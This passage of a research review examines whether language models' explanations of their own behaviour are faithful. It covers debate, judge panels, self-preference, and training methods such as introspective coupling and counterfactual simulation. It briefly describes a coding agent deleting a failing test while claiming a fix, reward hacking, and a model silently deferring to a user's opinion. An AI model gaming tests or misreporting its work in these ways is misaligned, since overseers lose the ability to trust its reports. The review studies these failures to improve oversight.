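Explanations that hadn't been through the full loop made predictions worse than having no explanations. The number of explanations mattered much less, with accuracy at 91.8% for 10 explanations, 92.1% for 50 and 92.0% for 200. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from correcting explanations against results, and only slightly from collecting more of them.

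However, the explanations describe patterns in data, not the behaviour of a separate target model. Li defines a faithful explanation as one close to the true relationship between features and outcomes. An example in the paper shows that a model can predict well without matching that relationship. Li generated credit scores from a formula in which the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments (25.0 against 24.0). Several models learned to predict the scores about equally well, but according to SHAP, one neural network relied more on missed payments (25.4 against 22.6).

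If SHAP's explanation of that network is correct, missed payments matter more to the network, even though they don't in the formula. A vote over explanations of all the models would probably discard this claim, since most of the explanations rank the two features the other way round. Voting is useful for learning about credit scores, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know why this network rejected an applicant.

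### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped model judges more than consultancy on questions about a text the judges couldn't read. Accuracy reached 75.6% with stronger judges, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Selecting debaters for their ability to win raised the judges' accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

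Later results have been less consistent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so debaters may have helped largely by supplying evidence the judge couldn't see. Debaters who argue about a target model's reasons usually have no such evidence. Unless they can read its activations or rerun it, they know no more about its computation than the judge does.

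Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two.

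In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after receiving a critique. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

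*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models as judges of claims about unfamiliar technology. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser did not improve people's accuracy.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Debate may still limit the damage from a bad adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single adviser helped model judges more than debate did when the adviser was right, but misled them badly when it was wrong. Debate gave steadier results.

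Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. When similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. Discussion among similar models can thus remove a correct answer that an independent vote would have recorded. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

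These experiments all score verdicts about facts or solutions. If two models debated why the target model diagnosed heart disease, one explanation might win simply because it was more plausible.

### Judges that favour their own text

A model that chooses the best explanation may favour one it wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. However, when *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on the same answers, some rated their own answers much higher than other judges did and some rated them lower, with differences ranging from −38% to +90%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style and fine-tuning data as ways to reduce the bias.

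Judges that don't score their own text may still favour models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for this preference in panels where no judge scores its own output. The preference is hard to measure because the related models may have written better answers.

A judge can also favour a similar model because the two make the same mistakes, even if it has no preference for that model's style. Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. Similarly, a judge that assumes a flat ST segment must have been decisive will approve every explanation based on the same assumption. The researchers recommend checking each judge against known answers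 for each model it grades. For explanations, a sample of reruns could serve as those answers.

### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Suppose that five explainers from different families all name age as the reason for the older patient's diagnosis. How much this tells us depends on how often they would name age if it had not been decisive:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(all name age, if age was decisive) / P(all name age, if it was not)

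Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that age was decisive. If all five models name age in 80% of the cases where it was decisive and 10% of the cases where it was not, their agreement raises that probability to 89%. If they instead name it in 80% and 75% of those cases, the probability rises only to 52%.

Agreement can be strong evidence, as it was when Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for a secret word ten times. But wrong explanations are more likely to agree than wrong guesses about a secret word, because only a few reasons sound sensible, while wrong guesses can be spread over many words. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar misleading explanations in the traffic dilemma.

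Disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not prove that an explanation is false. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared models' rankings of the features behind their decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, and two other models often scored between 0 and 0.5. The study measures faithfulness separately, since a model could repeat the same false ranking every time. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so some disagreement may reflect real differences between the runs.

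An experiment could separate faithfulness from a shared sense of what sounds plausible by changing the cause while keeping the case the same:

1. Researchers train two versions of a target model that give the same diagnoses for a set of patients. One relies on age and the other on the ST segment, which the researchers confirm by editing other profiles.
2. Explainers from several families explain each diagnosis. In one condition they read only the patient's profile and the answer. In the other they also read that version's answers about ten other patients, chosen so that the two versions differ.
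3. The researchers compare how often the explainers agree on age for each version.

Explainers given only the profile and the answer receive identical text for both versions, so their agreement measures only what they find plausible and can't show which version they are explaining. If the extra answers lead them to agree on age for one version and on the ST segment for the other, their agreement does depend on the version being explained.

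Trained differences may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the researchers should also use cases like those from CHIVE. A panel of explainers might well make the same mistake as Qwen3-8B, which credited the popularity of *Phineas and Ferb* rather than its place in the list. Other models could rate how plausible each proposed cause sounds, without knowing the results of any edits. The researchers could then compare causes with similar ratings and check whether editing the ones named by more explainers had larger effects. If it didn't, counting the explainers' votes would add nothing to the plausibility ratings.

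## Can a model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

Debates and votes leave the explainers themselves unchanged. Developers can instead train a model to explain its own behaviour, provided they can work out what a correct explanation would be. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Run the model on an input with a certain feature and again without it. Suppose the model answers "heart disease" when the user adds "I'm fairly sure he's ill", and "no heart disease" when the user doesn't.
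2. Turn the result into a correct explanation: "Without the user's remark, the answer would change to 'no heart disease'."
3. Train the model to give that explanation, and repeat with thousands of other inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models this way on CHIVE's experiments, and Li and colleagues did so on planted hints. This training changes the model's weights, so it can also change the behaviour that the explanations describe.

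### Explanations that keep up with the model

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a correct explanation can become false. Before training, a model answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't, so it is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint, which makes that explanation false. The model could still repeat the explanation it was trained on, or it could describe its new behaviour.

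The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a two-part loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log p(correct explanation) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first part shrinks as the model gives the correct explanation a higher probability. The KL divergence grows as the model's ordinary answers move away from those of the original model. Its weight is λ, which was 1 in the main experiments.

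Even with this penalty, training changed the model's behaviour slightly, so the original and trained models needed different explanations in some cases. The table shows how often the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour in those cases.

| Inputs | What the researchers removed | Matched current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint suggesting an answer | 79% |
| Personal conflicts posted on Reddit | An instruction presenting the story as another person's post | 82% |
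| Requests the model might refuse | A statement of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

The explanations followed the trained model's behaviour even though every label described the original model, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. Without training, Qwen gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt.

The effect disappeared without the penalty (λ = 0). The explanations described the original model better than the current one, and the current model's behaviour drifted much further from the original's. In the hint experiment, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original's about 54% of the time by the end of training, compared with 86% with the penalty.

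Guo and colleagues suspect that coupling requires labels that stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share was correct. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct, but not when 60% were. But 70% is not a general threshold, because labels from Llama 3.1 8B still produced coupling even though they agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions. With those labels, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, increased the drift but strengthened the coupling. The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

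They also looked for a link inside the model between its answer and its explanation. They took pairs of prompts with the same hint, where the hint changed the answer to only one of the questions. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the original.

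This suggests that the answer and the explanation share much of their computation. However, these correlations concern the answer the model gives with the hint, and a correct explanation also depends on what the model would answer without the hint. For the answer without the hint, copying activations produced a clear correlation in only one of the two directions, and the researchers can't explain why.

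In another experiment bearing on privileged access, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the trained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, about 10 percentage points below the trained model's accuracy about itself. This is stronger evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself than earlier comparisons gave, since closely related models had usually done about as well as the target. But the copy's explanations also tracked its own behaviour, which would have made them less accurate about the trained model.

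The simplest reading is that the trained model works out what it would answer without the hint and reports the result. This skill is useful but narrow, because the question already names the hint and the model doesn't have to discover what influenced it or describe how the influence worked.

### Training on the words that mattered

Researchers can also take their labels from attribution scores. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* calculates these by blanking out one word at a time:

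influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, and "hate" has the most influence on that verdict. "Hate" then becomes the label for a one-word explanation. It is also the word changed to make a redaction, "I [REDACTED] waking up early", and a counterfactual, "I love waking up early". The table shows how often such explanations changed the answer on short social media posts, for a 13-billion-weight model based on Llama 2.

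| Explanation | Before training | After training on explanations | After training on correct sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important word | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Redaction | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| Counterfactual | 30% | 60% | 27% |

The control in the last column shows that extra practice at the task doesn't produce the gain. But when the same model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training lowered the success rate of its counterfactuals from 24% to 19%. The labels were also imperfect. Blanking out the chosen word changed the answer in only about 30% of the sampled training examples, since removing a single word is often not enough.

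*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to free-text explanations. Its dataset, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, contains about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 answers. For each answer, an attribution method ranks the question's words by how much they contributed to the answer, and then by how much they contributed to each of five explanations. Training makes the model more likely to write the explanation whose ranking is closest to the answer's, and less likely to write the one whose ranking is furthest away.

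On ECQA, the average rank correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Similar gains appeared on question sets the model hadn't trained on, but they mostly disappeared when the researchers switched to a different attribution method. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method measures a different notion of importance.

Two attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients, seem to agree no more than random rankings would, although Admoni and colleagues describe their agreement as moderate. In their results, the methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would give the same figures on average. If the two methods don't agree on which explanation is best, training a model to score well on one of them is weak evidence that its explanations have become more faithful.

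The researchers argue that the model isn't exploiting quirks of the method, because a second similarity score, which they didn't train on, rose by up to 93%. But that score uses the same attributions, and the 93% increase was from about 0.011 to 0.021. Neither score reflects what the explanation claims. For example, "The word 'sails' played no part in this answer" depends on the word "sails" about as much as the opposite claim does.

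### Rewarding what the model writes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanations and a program or another model scores them, so it needs no example explanations to copy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the inserted-word test. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation of the new answer earns a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the insertion hadn't changed the answer, the rewards would be reversed.

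Half of the training examples contained an insertion that mattered, so always or never mentioning the inserted word would score only 0.5 on average. For random words, the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. The models became good at this, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but their free-text explanations still tended to omit the inserted word or deny its effect. A developer who tests only with yes/no questions could therefore overestimate what users will learn from an ordinary explanation. The results for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer, are less reliable because the paper gives identical scores for both kinds of training, to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

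In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's answers. The target model answers a question that contains a cue, and a simulator model reads its reasoning and predicts what the target would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the target rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times to produce a version that leads to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

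In one test, a user asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whether it was morally unacceptable to have eaten her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion, called the act minor and agreed with her, without acknowledging that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it still agreed with her, but it stated in its reasoning that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match her view.

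Turpin and colleagues used a similar rewriting method in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for instance by following a cue to the expected answer. Hase and Potts compared the two methods on exam questions and found that their own improved the detection score by 27 points, while Turpin and colleagues' method improved it by 5.

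*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) concerns the related idea of rewarding a model for admitting misconduct. Some admissions are easier to check than the reasons a model gives for its behaviour. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and claims to have fixed the bug, the record of its actions shows the deletion, so nobody has to run the agent again. But neither the record nor a confession that only acknowledged the deletion would show what led to it. The choice of reward also matters, because training would favour concealment if the model lost its task reward by admitting the deletion, and would favour false confessions if every admission earned a reward.

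### From planted cues to ordinary questions

Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on planted cues and 2 points on general questions, but the two figures measure different things. The score for cues combines two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 50% of the influenced answers and correctly clears 98% of the others has a G-mean of 0.70. The 35 points are points of G-mean, although the paper's abstract calls them "accuracy points".

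The figure for general questions is ordinary prediction accuracy. A model wrote related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least", and the researchers kept those on which the simulator's own answer differed from the target's. To measure how much the target's reasoning contributes, they also had the simulator predict from the target's first answer alone.

The contribution of the reasoning rose on two of the four datasets, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, accuracy improved because the target's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning, so even a gain of 2 points overstates how much the explanations improved. On a fifth dataset, of general exam questions, accuracy fell slightly.

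An experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why cues are so much easier than general follow-up questions. They moved the cue from the original question to the one whose answer the simulator had to predict. The target then had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, and could only guess which cue to discuss. A general follow-up question can change almost anything, so the target again has little idea what its explanation needs to cover.

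The other methods show a similar pattern, in which gains extend to new questions more readily than to new kinds of influence.

| Training | Where the gains carried over | Where they were weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Behaviour that the model learned without explanations | Not tested on other kinds of cue |
| *Investigating Training and Generalization* | Important words on new tasks (4 to 7 points in two examples) | Redactions and counterfactuals on new tasks |
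| Admoni and colleagues | New question sets | Other attribution methods |
| Cheah and colleagues | New question sets | Inserted opinions, after training on random words (0.18 at best) |
| Hase and Potts | New cues and new question sets | Cues against an answer |

Guo and colleagues taught a model to answer nonsense questions, such as which label an invented classification assigns to a "sorvian crystal", without training it to explain those answers. It correctly explained how a hint affected its answer in 90.5% of cases. When the researchers trained models on other data that changed the models' existing behaviour, such as empathetic dialogue that made them more likely to go along with a hint, the explanations changed too. Developers might therefore not have to make new training labels every time they update a model. But the explanations were still about the same kind of cue as in training.

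Hase and Potts found that training helped much less with some kinds of cue than with others. After training on cues that favoured an answer, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72%. They then trained it on cues that counted against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, and G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, so it had probably learned something too specific to them. The researchers suspect that it handles negation badly.

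More varied training might help, since the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wide range of conversations also improved on planted cues.

### How a score can rise without better explanations

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour by changing the behaviour. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions affected the model's decisions before training, and never updated those labels. They acknowledge that some of their gains may have come from the model's decisions shifting towards the labels. They also say in one place that they evaluated explanations against the trained model's decisions, and in another that they used the original model's, so it is unclear which they used for the final scores. If they used the original model's, a trained model could score well by accurately describing an earlier version of itself.

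Guo and colleagues' comparison would settle this. A tester reruns the trained model with and without each feature, and looks only at cases where the old and new behaviour require different explanations.

Training on a chain of thought carries an extra risk, because the text can influence the answer. A model that has learned to write "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" may defer to the user partly because it has written that. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to examples where the reasoning helped the simulator could make cues change the answers more often. With the weight they chose, cues changed the answers of large models about as often as before. Anyone reporting such a gain should also report how often the cue changes the answer before and after training.

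A model can also score well by learning which cues usually change answers. If a cue changes 80% of the answers in a test set, a model that always reports a change is right 80% of the time. One control is to train a second copy on the same explanations after shuffling them among questions with the same kind of cue. The wording and the share of changed answers stay the same, but the explanations no longer show which answers the cue changed. If the model trained on the unshuffled explanations scores higher than this copy, only the difference could count as evidence that it learned to report individual influences.

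Even that advantage might come from something any capable model could learn, such as that hints matter more on hard questions. A second control is therefore to train an outside model on the same correct labels, as in Karvonen and colleagues' test, where the outside model matched the target.

The test should also differ from the training signal. A model trained on attributions should be tested on edited inputs, and a model trained on planted cues should be tested on influences nobody planted, such as the position of *Phineas and Ferb* in a list. The test question shouldn't mention the list's order, because identifying the influence is the hardest part of the explanation and the model should have to do it unaided.
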